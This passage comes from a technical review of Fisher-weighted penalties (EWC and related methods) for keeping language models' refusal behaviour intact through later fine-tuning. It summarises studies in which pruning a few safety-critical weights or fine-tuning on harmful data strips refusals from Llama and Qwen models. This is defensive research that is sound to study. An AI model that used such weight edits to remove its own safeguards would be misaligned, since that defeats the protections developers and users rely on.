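Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, turned this into a training method. They started from Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a hypothesis as data arrive, and treated each possible setting of the weights as a hypothesis. Let $\mathcal D_A$ be the safety data and $\mathcal D_B$ the maths data. If the two sets are independent once the weights are fixed, Bayes' rule gives

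$$\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal D_A,\mathcal D_B)=\log p(\mathcal D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal D_A)-\log p(\mathcal D_B\mid\mathcal D_A)$$

The first term on the right is the maths loss with its sign reversed. The last term does not depend on $\theta$, so training can ignore it. The middle term contains all the information the safety data provide about the weights. In principle, a developer who knew that term could train on the maths data alone and get the same result as training on both datasets.

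Nobody can compute the middle term exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which replaces a complicated distribution with a bell curve centred on its peak. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, gives the fullest derivation. If safety training has reached a minimum at $\theta_0$, the slope there is zero and the first term that matters is the curvature:

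$$-\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal D_A)\approx\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta_0)+\text{constant}$$

If the model also predicts the safety data well, $H$ is close to $N_A F$, where $N_A$ is the number of safety examples, plus a term for whatever the developer assumed about the weights before seeing any data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) drops that extra term. It also drops the off-diagonal entries of $F$, since the full matrix for a seven-billion-weight model would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. Finally, it replaces $N_A$ with an adjustable strength $\lambda$. The loss for the later fine-tuning is then

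$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs, one for each weight, that pull the weights back to their old values. The pull on weight $i$ is $\lambda F_{ii}(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})$, so a weight with a large Fisher entry has a stiff spring. The pull is zero at the start of fine-tuning because the weights have not yet moved, so the first step is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning.

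The Bayesian argument suggests setting $\lambda$ to $N_A/N_B$ if the task loss is an average over $N_B$ examples. $\lambda$ would be 2 with the 10,000 safety examples and 5,000 maths problems that Alssum and colleagues used. In practice, researchers search for a value that works, partly because the bell curve is only an approximation. A developer may also care more about preventing bomb-making instructions than about maths scores, and the ratio of example counts doesn't reflect that priority.

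EWC works only if some setting of the weights close to the old one suits both tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that this is likely in a large network, because many settings perform equally well. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) lists this requirement as a limitation of EWC, since some pairs of tasks may have no such setting.

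Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on small networks. They trained one to recognise handwritten digits after shuffling the pixels of every image in the same random order, then trained it on the same digits with a second shuffle, and then a third. With ordinary training, it quickly forgot the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to every weight equally protected the first task much better but left the network unable to learn the second properly. With EWC, it learned the second without forgetting the first. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication with the same title as the original paper, also found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting but made learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

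### A third round of training

Developers often fine-tune a safety-trained model more than once, for example on maths and then on customer service. For the second round, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the original EWC penalty, anchored at $\theta_0$, and adding one for maths, anchored at the weights after maths training. Huszár showed that this counts the safety data twice, because the first penalty already pulled the weights towards $\theta_0$ during maths training. The Bayesian derivation leads to a single penalty, anchored at the weights from the last completed task, that uses the sum of the Fisher matrices from all earlier tasks.

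The error appears even with one weight. Suppose safety is best at 0 and maths at 1, both with a curvature of 1. EWC stops at 0.5, which is also the best compromise. Two separate penalties, one anchored at 0 and the other at 0.5, have their combined minimum at 0.25, so during the third task they pull the weight back towards safety and away from maths. Huszár's single penalty stays centred on 0.5.

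Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied in 2018, under a title that calls the original penalty "empirically valid" (cited in *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights calculated by modern methods*, 2022). The dispute matters less for safety than for continual learning in general, because the error favours whichever task came first, and a developer whose first task was safety training may be happy with that.

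### Two other ways to score a weight

EWC measures importance once, after safety training has finished. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, proposed measuring it during that training. Synaptic Intelligence counts a weight as important if moving it a short distance accounted for much of the fall in the loss:

$$\omega_i=-\int g_i(t)\,\theta_i'(t)\,dt,\qquad\Omega_i=\frac{\omega_i}{\Delta_i^2+\xi}$$

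Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss for weight $i$, $\theta_i'$ is the speed at which the weight moves, $\Delta_i$ is the total distance it moved, and $\xi$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In practice the integral is a running sum of each gradient multiplied by the step that followed it. The penalty in later training is $c\sum_i\Omega_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$, where $c$ sets its strength. For a bowl-shaped loss $\tfrac12h(\theta-\theta_0)^2$, a weight that travels a distance $d$ to the bottom lowers the loss by $\tfrac12hd^2$. Dividing by $d^2$ gives $\tfrac12h$, so at $c=1$ the penalty equals the original loss.

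Synaptic Intelligence requires a record of the safety training, which a company that downloads a finished model doesn't have. *Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) adds that the method underrates some weights when the network starts out pretrained, because a weight can be essential to the new skill even if it moved little during training. This objection applies to safety training, which also starts from a pretrained model.

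Their own method, Memory Aware Synapses, counts a weight as important if a small change to it alters the network's output, whatever the correct output would have been:

$$\Omega_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f(x_k)\rVert^2}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

The vector $f(x_k)$ is the network's output for input $x_k$. Aljundi and colleagues use its squared length, $\lVert f\rVert^2$, so that each input needs only one gradient. The penalty has the same form as before, $\lambda\sum_i\Omega_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$. The method needs no labels, which they present as an advantage over EWC, but the exact Fisher matrix doesn't need them either.

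The three methods measure nearly the same thing. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) found that both alternatives approximate the square root of the diagonal Fisher. This is fairly easy to see for Memory Aware Synapses, whose formula comes close to averaging the absolute size of the log-probability's gradient when a network is confident. The Fisher averages the gradient's square.

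Synaptic Intelligence resembles Fisher information only by accident. It uses the same small batch of examples to determine both the gradient and the step, so random error in the gradient is squared and doesn't average out. In Benzing's tests on shuffled digits, this error was five to six times as large as the quantity the method is meant to measure. Removing the error lowered average accuracy from 97.2% to 96.3%, while a version that measured only the error still scored 97.2%. The Fisher diagonal, its square root and Memory Aware Synapses scored within 0.2 points of one another on the digits and within 0.6 points on a harder set of photographs. On this evidence, the choice among these three matters little for small image networks. EWC, which uses the Fisher diagonal, has the clearest justification and needs only the finished model and some prompts.

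### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, both 0 after safety training, and the Fisher entries for safety are 9 and 1 with no interaction between them. The safety cost of moving is then $\tfrac12(9\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$. The new task is best at $(1,1)$, with the loss

$$L_{\text{task}}=\tfrac12\left[(\theta_1-1)^2+(\theta_2-1)^2\right]$$

which starts at 1. Without a penalty, training goes all the way to $(1,1)$, where the task loss is 0 and the safety cost is 5. With EWC at $\lambda=1$, each weight stops where the pull of the task equals the pull of its spring. For the first weight this means $1-\theta_1=9\theta_1$, or $\theta_1=0.1$. For the second, $1-\theta_2=\theta_2$, or $\theta_2=0.5$. The task loss is then 0.53 and the safety cost 0.17.

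For a fair comparison, the other penalties need strengths that give the same task loss:

| Penalty | Final weights | Task loss | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 0 | 5 |
| Same for both weights | (0.27, 0.27) | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Square root of Fisher (3 and 1) | (0.17, 0.39) | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| EWC (9 and 1) | (0.10, 0.50) | 0.53 | 0.17 |

*Each penalised run gives up the same amount of task learning; lower safety cost is better.*

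An unweighted penalty removes most of the damage to safety, and the Fisher weights roughly halve what remains. Using the square root of the Fisher weights, which is close to what Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses do, gives most of that improvement. In this idealised case EWC is the best possible choice, since no other point with a task loss of 0.53 does less damage to safety. But EWC still has to trade task learning against safety. At $\lambda=10$ the damage falls to 0.005, but the task loss is 0.90, so the model has learned very little.

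EWC's advantage comes entirely from the second weight, which fine-tuning can change to improve task performance with little harm to safety. If the task depended only on the first weight, fine-tuning with an unweighted penalty of strength 9 would end at the same point as EWC, and the Fisher information would add nothing. Poisoned fine-tuning may be closer to this case because it rewards the changes that the penalty resists.

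### What the derivation assumes

The formula is accurate only for small changes. In the one-weight model that refuses 99% of the time, suppose fine-tuning lowers the log-odds from 4.6 to 0, so the model refuses half the time. The exact divergence is 0.64, but the formula gives 0.10. The estimate is too low because it uses the Fisher information measured before fine-tuning, which is small when the refusal probability is near 1 and grows as that probability falls toward one half.

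Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a similar weakness when they added random noise to the weights of a network trained to play an Atari game and measured its score. Noise scaled to be larger where the Fisher entries were small did less harm than uniform noise, so the entries did help identify which weights mattered. But noise only in directions where the Fisher information was zero should have done no harm, and it did about as much as the scaled noise. They concluded that their method was too confident that some weights were unimportant.

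The Bayesian derivation also requires that safety training has converged to a minimum of the safety loss. For convenience, Springer and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the reference model's answers match the ideal distribution exactly, which makes the rise in safety loss equal to the KL divergence. Real models don't match it exactly. If the safety data contain only refusals, the one-weight model at 99% has not converged, and its loss still has a nonzero slope. Lowering $s$ by 0.5 raises the safety loss by 0.0065, about five times the 0.0012 that the formula gives. Most of the difference comes from this slope, which the derivation set to zero.

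The KL derivation doesn't require the model to have converged, because the divergence from the reference model is always smallest at the reference model. But the resulting penalty preserves whatever the reference model does, including its mistakes. If the model already explains how to commit a certain kind of fraud, the penalty also resists changes to that answer.

Finally, the prompts have to represent the behaviour that matters. $F$ is an average over the prompts, so a kind of request that makes up 1% of them has a weight of only 1% in the average, however serious the harm. Pascanu and Bengio note that the average can use a mix of inputs that differs from the training data, to focus on certain types. A developer could therefore include more of the rare but dangerous requests. This would increase the penalty on changing the weights that affect the model's responses to them, leaving the model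 less free to learn the new task.

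## Is safety behaviour concentrated in a few weights or directions?

A Fisher-weighted penalty interferes little with learning a new task only if two conditions hold. Refusals must depend on a small part of the weight space, so that most changes go unpenalised, and the model must be able to learn the task through those unpenalised changes. The second weight in the two-weight example met both conditions. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in real models by deleting weights, freezing them, comparing the directions in which training moves them, and measuring Fisher curvature directly.

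### Removing weights and freezing them

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat and its 13B version that matter for refusing and for little else. They scored every weight twice, first on harmful requests paired with the model's own refusals and then on ordinary Alpaca instructions. The score was

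$$I_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight and $L(x)$ the loss on example $x$. It estimates how much the loss would change if someone set the weight to zero. (The diagonal Fisher averages the square of the same gradient, and describes small moves instead.) They then took the weights with the highest safety scores and discarded any that also scored high on ordinary instructions.

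Setting the remaining weights, less than 3% of the total, to zero raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests was 58% beforehand and stayed above 50%. Without the discarding step, deleting the top safety weights cut accuracy to about 35%, so many of the weights that matter most for refusals also matter for other tasks. Another version of the test removed directions instead of single weights. Each weight matrix has up to 4,096 directions. Removing the six most important for safety, after excluding whatever overlapped with the 96 most important for ordinary instructions, raised the ASR to 71% and left accuracy at 58%.

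So far this is what a Fisher penalty needs. But Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7B model on Alpaca while holding the top-scoring safety weights fixed, and this protected very little:

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

*ASR after fine-tuning in Wei and colleagues' experiment; lower is safer.*

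Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. A simpler possibility is that a layer's output depends on all its weights together, so changes to the free weights can cancel what the frozen ones contribute. Either way, deleting 3% of the weights shows only that refusals need them. Protecting refusals by freezing those weights depends on the much stronger claim that no change to the other 97% can break them.

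Freezing worked better for Kim, Won and colleagues (2026). In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, they fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on a new task and measured an average ASR of 53.8% over four kinds of attack. Freezing 10%, 30% and 50% of the weights reduced it to 34.0%, 21.4% and 18.4%. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K maths problems. Freezing the weights that mattered most to refusals cut the ASR from 20.8% to 9.2%, while maths accuracy fell only from 41.2% to 40.4%. Each setting had one training run, but the result is fairly direct evidence for the second condition, since the model learned maths nearly as well without changing the frozen weights. Wei and colleagues may have got a different result because Alpaca, unlike GSM8K, trains a model to comply with instructions of every kind.

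Other reports of successful freezing seem less reliable. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, cite one report of freezing a band of middle layers and another of freezing "safety neurons" (whole rows or columns of a weight matrix). They could not reproduce the procedure for choosing the layers. When Kim, Won and colleagues tried two versions of the neuron method on the maths task, the ASR was 27.2% and 20.7%, no real improvement on the 20.8% from ordinary fine-tuning.

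Li and colleagues mainly asked whether a method finds the same weights when it starts from different harmful requests. They ran Wei and colleagues' scoring on ten datasets and divided the number of weights selected on all ten by the number selected on at least one. This ratio was between 0.28 and 0.46, depending on the model and the cut-off, and fell to between 0.15 and 0.26 once they removed weights that also mattered for ordinary instructions. A second score, based on each layer's outputs, gave ratios of 0.55 to 0.72 before that removal. They describe the overlap as low to moderate and doubt that a stable safety region exists.

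That may be too pessimistic, because agreement among ten datasets is a strict test. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have practically nothing in common, so an overlap of 0.3 means there is a real core of shared weights. But much of the selection outside that core depends on the prompts. When each dataset covered a single category, such as drugs or cybercrime, categories with more similar requests generally produced more similar sets of weights. A developer who computes Fisher information from one kind of request is therefore likely to miss some of the weights that matter for another.

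Researchers also disagree about where the safety-critical weights are. Wei and colleagues found that safety and general ability overlap less in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, than in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) locates many safety-critical weights in the middle attention layers, but in late MLP layers for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights.

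### Do refusals and maths use different directions?

Single weights may be the wrong unit to study. In the earlier example with Fisher entries of 5 and 4, freezing one weight would not have stopped changes to the other from altering the answers. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested directions instead of single weights, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

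Ponkshe and colleagues subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and found the directions along which alignment had changed the weights most. Fine-tuning on harmful answers and fine-tuning on maths both produced updates that were spread evenly across directions. A quarter of the directions contained about a quarter of the update, whether the researchers chose the top directions or random ones. If the top directions encoded safety, the update from harmful answers should have been mainly along them and the update from maths mainly along others.

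The top directions had more effect on behaviour than random ones. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on harmful answers raised its average harm score from 1.74 to 3.41 out of 5, and fine-tuning it on maths raised its accuracy from 20% to 30%. Ponkshe and colleagues then kept only the part of each update that lay within half of the directions. The top half preserved 52% of the rise in harm and 60% of the gain in maths, while a random half preserved 25% and 50%. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions are general learning directions, which amplify whatever a model is being taught. In this model, the top half's advantage over a random half was larger for harm than for maths, which hints at some specialisation, but the accuracies are rounded too coarsely to confirm it.

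They also tried to filter out harm by fine-tuning models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then removing the top alignment directions from the update. Maths accuracy dropped faster than when they removed random directions, and harm dropped at about the same rate. This result counts against any defence meant to delete those directions from an update while preserving task performance.

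Their last test on the weights compared whole updates with one another. Let $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ hold the leading directions of two updates, $k_V$ and $k_W$ of them. The overlap is

$$\text{MSO}=\frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)}$$

which is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning push refusals in opposite ways, so if safety had its own subspace, their updates should overlap most. They never did, in any layer of any model. In the aligned models, the largest overlap was between harmful fine-tuning and maths. Some of that may come from the design, because those two updates start from the same aligned model and the alignment update starts from the base model. But in models that had received only safety training, the maths update overlapped most with the safety update, and a shared starting point can't explain that.

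None of this rules out Fisher protection. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the directions along which weights had moved, which need not be the ones refusals are sensitive to. Weights can move a long way in a flat direction because the movement barely changes the loss. They also accept that, in a given model, researchers can find directions that strongly control refusal. They reject the idea of a stable subspace that serves safety alone, but a Fisher penalty doesn't depend on one. It can resist movement along a direction that maths and refusals share, though how much this would impair maths is an open question.

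Measurements by Kim, Won and colleagues suggest that safety and maths can be partly separated. The researchers described each weight matrix in new coordinates, built from the patterns that safety examples produce in the layer's inputs, and again protected the 10% of coefficients most important to refusals. On new examples, the protected part covered 53% of the layer inputs' energy (their squared size) for safety prompts and 36% for maths problems, compared with 32% and 29% with ordinary weights. The new coordinates therefore raised the ratio of safety to maths from 1.12 to 1.48, but the protected part still covered more than a third of the input energy for maths problems.

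In training, the change of coordinates reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 9.2% to 6.9% and maths accuracy from 40.4% to 39.0%. Freezing just 1% of the new coefficients worked as well as freezing 10%, with an ASR of 6.8%. Perhaps very few directions matter, or perhaps part of the improvement comes from the optimiser, AdamW, which scales its steps separately for each coordinate. Changing the coordinates therefore changes the training even if nothing is frozen. A run in the new coordinates with no coefficients frozen would distinguish the two explanations.

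### How concentrated is the Fisher matrix?

Guo and colleagues, whose harsh fine-tuning runs raised Llama-3.1-8B's ASR to 75%, also measured Fisher curvature. For each weight matrix they computed an empirical Fisher from 100 harmful requests with written refusals, and another from 100 science questions with correct answers. They then calculated how much of the curvature lies along the single stiffest direction of each matrix:

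$$R(1)=\frac{\sum_b\lambda_{b,1}}{\sum_b\sum_{j=1}^{64}\lambda_{b,j}}$$

Here $\lambda_{b,j}$ is the $j$th largest eigenvalue of matrix $b$, and the total includes only the top 64. The stiffest direction's share of the total was 0.491 for safety and 0.271 for science. The gap was much wider in the second-to-last layer, at 0.718 against 0.223. The five stiffest directions together had overall shares of 0.657 for safety and 0.516 for science. Guo and colleagues also estimated that 8 directions matter for safety and 11 for science, which is a small difference.

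They describe the safety Fisher as low-rank, but the method guarantees that. An empirical Fisher built from $N$ examples is

$$\hat F=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N g_i\,g_i^\top$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for example $i$. Each term has rank one, so the sum has rank at most $N$. With 100 examples, at most 100 eigenvalues can be above zero, even for a matrix with tens of millions of weights and even if refusals depended on every one of them. The same limit applies to any Fisher spectrum estimated from a sample of gradients, including those of Springer and colleagues. A low measured rank is therefore no evidence that safety is low-dimensional. The comparison with science is evidence of something, because both matrices came from 100 examples and so faced the same limit.

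What it is evidence of is less clear. The nonzero eigenvalues of $\hat F$ are the same as those of a 100-by-100 table whose entries are $g_i^\top g_j/N$, so the spectrum depends only on how long the gradients are and how closely they point in the same direction. Suppose that all 100 gradients for a matrix have the same length and that every pair has the same cosine similarity $c$, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Then

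$$R(1)=\frac{1+99c}{64+36c}$$

A gradient similarity of 0.37 between examples gives the safety result, and a similarity of 0.18 gives the science result. The gap between the two results could therefore simply mean that refusal examples produce more similar gradients than science answers do.

The wording of the answers is one reason to expect that. GPT-4o wrote all the refusals, and they tend to use the same few phrases, while the answers to 100 science questions have little in common. Gradients cancel on average over answers the model samples itself, but they need not do so over fixed answers. The stiffest direction could then partly be the one that would teach the model GPT-4o's wording. Guo and colleagues took these measurements before their extra safety training, when the model had not yet learned those refusals. A developer would instead measure the safety-trained reference model.

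A better control would keep the sample size at 100 and vary the answers. If harmless questions with one stock reply gave an equally concentrated Fisher matrix, the concentration would come from repetition rather than safety. The concentration might still be useful. If a model refuses everything in nearly the same words, protecting the direction that controls those words would preserve its refusals. This would help less with a model that declines in varied ways or gives safe partial answers.

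### What training does to the curvature

Guo and colleagues next gave the model extra safety training on 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The largest safety eigenvalue fell about a hundredfold in most layers, which they interpret as alignment flattening the safety geometry. However, they measured the Fisher information on 100 of those same requests. Training on a refusal shrinks its gradient, and the eigenvalues scale with the square of the gradient's length, so a tenfold reduction in length would produce the whole drop.

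The exact Fisher matrix would probably have fallen too. In the one-weight model, the Fisher information drops a hundredfold when the probability of refusal rises from 50% to 99.75%. We also saw with that model that we can't tell from a low value how far the weights can move before the refusals stop.

After this safety training, they fine-tuned the model on 100 Alpaca examples. The largest safety eigenvalue in the last layer's MLP output matrix rose 11.2-fold, averaged over five estimates, while the largest safety eigenvalue in the middle layers continued to fall. As a control, they trained a separate model on science questions and then fine-tuned it on the same kind of data. Its last-layer eigenvalue for science rose only 1.2-fold, although the model's accuracy dropped from 90.9% to 77.4%.

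Some rise in the safety curvature is unsurprising, because a model that has stopped refusing has larger gradients on written refusals. Larger gradients alone don't explain why the rise occurred only in the last layers, so the location of the rise is more informative than its size.

### Is refusal lost in the last layer?

Guo and colleagues converted the model's internal state after each layer into scores for possible next tokens. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for words that begin a refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and higher. This suggests that the model still detects a problem with the request but no longer refuses it.

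They then used activation patching. They ran both models on the same harmful prompt and, at the point where the answer begins, replaced the fine-tuned model's internal state after one layer with the safety-trained model's. They measured the refusal margin, which is the score of the most likely refusal word minus that of the most likely compliant word. Patching the last layer restored 96.9% of the margin lost in fine-tuning. The reverse swap made the compliant word score higher than the refusal word in the safety-trained model.

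The 96.9% is little evidence that the damage is in the last layer, because almost any damage would give that result under their definition. After the last layer, the state passes only through a rescaling step and a final matrix that turns it into token scores. Copying the safety-trained model's final state therefore copies its first-word preferences, wherever in the network the two models began to differ. The smaller effects from patching earlier layers are more informative but not conclusive, since later layers can still use the fine-tuned model's states for the rest of the prompt.

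The speed of recovery is better evidence that the model keeps its knowledge of what to refuse. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on just 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to 0%. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the model's answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights. In a version with only 256 examples of extra safety training, the same phrase cut it from 85.7% to 34.9%.

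In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored safety behaviour using a single example, a request to bypass security checks paired with a two-sentence refusal. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems mixed with 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate (ASR) to 93.6%. Training on the refusal example for ten passes reduced the ASR to 0%, while maths accuracy stayed at 84.7%. Mistral-7B's ASR fell from 97.0% to 17.3%, somewhat below the 23.6% it had before any fine-tuning.

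Zhang and colleagues explain this by a low-rank safety gradient that points nearly opposite to the harmful one. A single example can supply only a narrow set of directions, so changing the weights along a few directions is clearly enough to restore refusals. There may still be many ways to lose the behaviour, as Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment suggests, and a penalty has to block every one that fine-tuning would take.

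Guo and colleagues' final test was whether gentler training avoids the problem. They compared full training with LoRA and with ASAM (adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation), an optimiser that looks for flat regions of the loss. Before each step, ASAM finds a small nearby change to the weights that would raise the loss, and it uses the gradient from there. All the models below started with an ASR of 0% after the 10,000-example safety training:

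| Model | Alpaca examples | Full training | ASAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% |

*ASR in Guo and colleagues' experiments, averaged over two runs; lower is safer.*

ASAM and LoRA both preserved refusals better than full training did, which Guo and colleagues attribute to limiting the sharp curvature near the output. The results don't isolate that cause, because ASAM flattens the loss on Alpaca rather than the loss on refusals, and both methods also damaged the model less overall. Llama scored 63.1% on the MMLU knowledge test before fine-tuning. After 100 examples, it scored 47.2% with full training, 53.2% with ASAM and 65.3% with LoRA. LoRA protected refusals best even though it restricts the weight changes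 without any information about safety. A Fisher penalty added to LoRA would have to target directions well enough to reduce the remaining attack success rate, which is 31% for Llama after 5,000 examples.

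## What is lost when the Fisher matrix is approximated in a large model?

The full Fisher matrix for LLaMA2-7B has 4.9×10¹⁹ entries, which would take up nearly 200 million terabytes at four bytes per entry. Even the block for a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 2.8×10¹⁴ entries and would take up more than 1,000 terabytes. The diagonal of the full matrix has only 7×10⁹ entries and takes up 28 gigabytes.

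Even keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix noticeably increases the memory needed for fine-tuning. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* that elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs a frozen copy of the old weights and an equally large set of Fisher values, as well as the weights in training. For a 7-billion-weight model, these take up 84 gigabytes at four bytes per number, not counting gradients and the optimiser's records.

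Developers save memory by discarding most of the matrix, and save time by taking shortcuts when estimating the rest. If a shortcut makes every entry too small by the same factor, increasing the penalty strength $\lambda$ corrects the error. The serious errors alter which weight changes get a large penalty.

### Ignoring interactions between weights

The diagonal Fisher sets every interaction between different weights to zero. Suppose two weights have the Fisher matrix

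$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Under the full Fisher matrix, the penalty for raising both weights by 1 is $\tfrac12(1+1+1.8)=1.9$, and the penalty for raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 is $\tfrac12(1+1-1.8)=0.1$. The diagonal approximation gives 1.0 for both moves, which is about half the full penalty for the first and ten times the full penalty for the second. Changing $\lambda$ can't correct both errors, because it multiplies both penalties by the same factor.

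The error from keeping only the diagonal can grow with the number of weights. If 100 weights each have a Fisher entry of 1 and an interaction of 0.9 with every other weight, raising them all by 1 gives a penalty of 4,505 under the full matrix but only 50 under the diagonal. Raising half of them by 1 and lowering the rest by 1 gives a penalty of 5 under the full matrix, but the diagonal still gives 50. Fine-tuning moves all the trainable weights together, so the diagonal could easily underestimate or overestimate the penalty.

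In work on image-generating diffusion models, Wang and colleagues trained a model small enough that its full empirical Fisher fit in memory, and compared the matrix with its diagonal. The diagonal's relative error was close to 1.0 at every noise level they tested, about the same as the error of a matrix of zeros. A rank-1 approximation, which keeps a single direction, had a lower error at medium and high noise levels.

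This error measure heavily penalizes the diagonal approximation because it adds up the squares of all the entries. With billions of weights, even very weak interactions between them can outweigh the diagonal in that sum. The rank-1 result also depends on the gradients from different examples pointing in nearly the same direction, which happens in diffusion models when an image is mostly noise. The refusal gradients that Guo and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B were less alike. The direction of highest curvature in each weight matrix held only about half of the curvature they counted, so a rank-1 penalty would leave the other half unprotected.

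### Keeping some of the interactions

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps many of the interactions within each layer. A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for the weights is $\delta x^\top$. The exact Fisher block is therefore an average of products of $\delta$ terms and $x$ terms. K-FAC averages the two separately and multiplies the results, as in the version that Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning*, apply to language models:

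$$F_W\approx G\otimes A,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by each entry of the other. K-FAC can store the two factors without computing their product. For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, both factors are also 4,096 by 4,096, so it stores about 34 million numbers instead of the 2.8×10¹⁴ in the layer's full Fisher matrix. That is still twice the number of weights in the layer. LLaMA2-7B's larger layers need a factor with 11,008 rows and columns, so K-FAC for the whole model takes about 17.5 billion numbers, or 2.5 times the memory of the diagonal.

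The factors also make it cheap to price a change to the layer. For a rank-one change $uv^\top$, the simplest that LoRA can make, the cost is

$$\tfrac12\,(u^\top G\,u)(v^\top A\,v)$$

*Learning in the Fisher Subspace* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to choose where LoRA training starts. The method estimates the Fisher penalty for each candidate direction and keeps the directions with the lowest penalties.

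K-FAC assumes the size of a layer's inputs is unrelated to the size of its gradients. Suppose an input feature equals 1 on the 1% of prompts that mention a weapon and 0 on the rest, and the gradient follows the same pattern. The true Fisher entry is 0.01, but K-FAC gives $0.01\times0.01=0.0001$. A rare feature that matters only on dangerous requests could therefore get a hundredth of the protection it needs. Measuring the Fisher on dangerous requests alone would reduce this error. K-FAC also usually ignores interactions between layers, so it would not capture when a change in one layer cancels a change in another.

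A low-rank sketch keeps the few directions with the largest eigenvalues and assigns no penalty to changes along the others. In the two-weight example, keeping one direction gives the correct penalty of 1.9 for raising both weights, but a penalty of 0 instead of 0.1 for raising one and lowering the other. The approximation is good if the discarded eigenvalues are small and few, but in a model with billions of weights, many small penalties could add up to a large one. Storage also limits the number of directions, since ten full-length directions for a 7-billion-weight model take 280 gigabytes.

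Han and colleagues avoid most of that storage by keeping only the leading eigenvectors of the two K-FAC factors. Using as few as 32 examples per task, they found that related tasks had more similar leading directions than unrelated ones. The result depended more on the number of examples and directions than on the choice of layers. This shows that a small sample can be enough to identify what kind of task a model is doing, but not that the leading directions include everything that could damage the task.

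Random projection compresses each gradient $g$ into a much shorter list of random combinations of its entries. Compressing the weight change $\Delta\theta$ in the same way makes it possible to estimate the dot product $g^\top\Delta\theta$ from the two short lists. Squaring that product and averaging over examples gives the Fisher cost. With 10,000 numbers per gradient, the typical error in the dot product is about 1% of the product of the two vectors' lengths. This is accurate enough when an update points clearly along a refusal gradient, but if the cosine similarity between the update and the gradient is only 0.001, the random error is ten times the signal. Projection is therefore good at finding a few dominant directions but unreliable for adding up many slight ones.

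### Using fixed answers

The answers used to compute the Fisher matrix matter as much as which of its entries are kept. The empirical Fisher uses fixed answers from a dataset instead of the model's own, and for safety these are usually written refusals.

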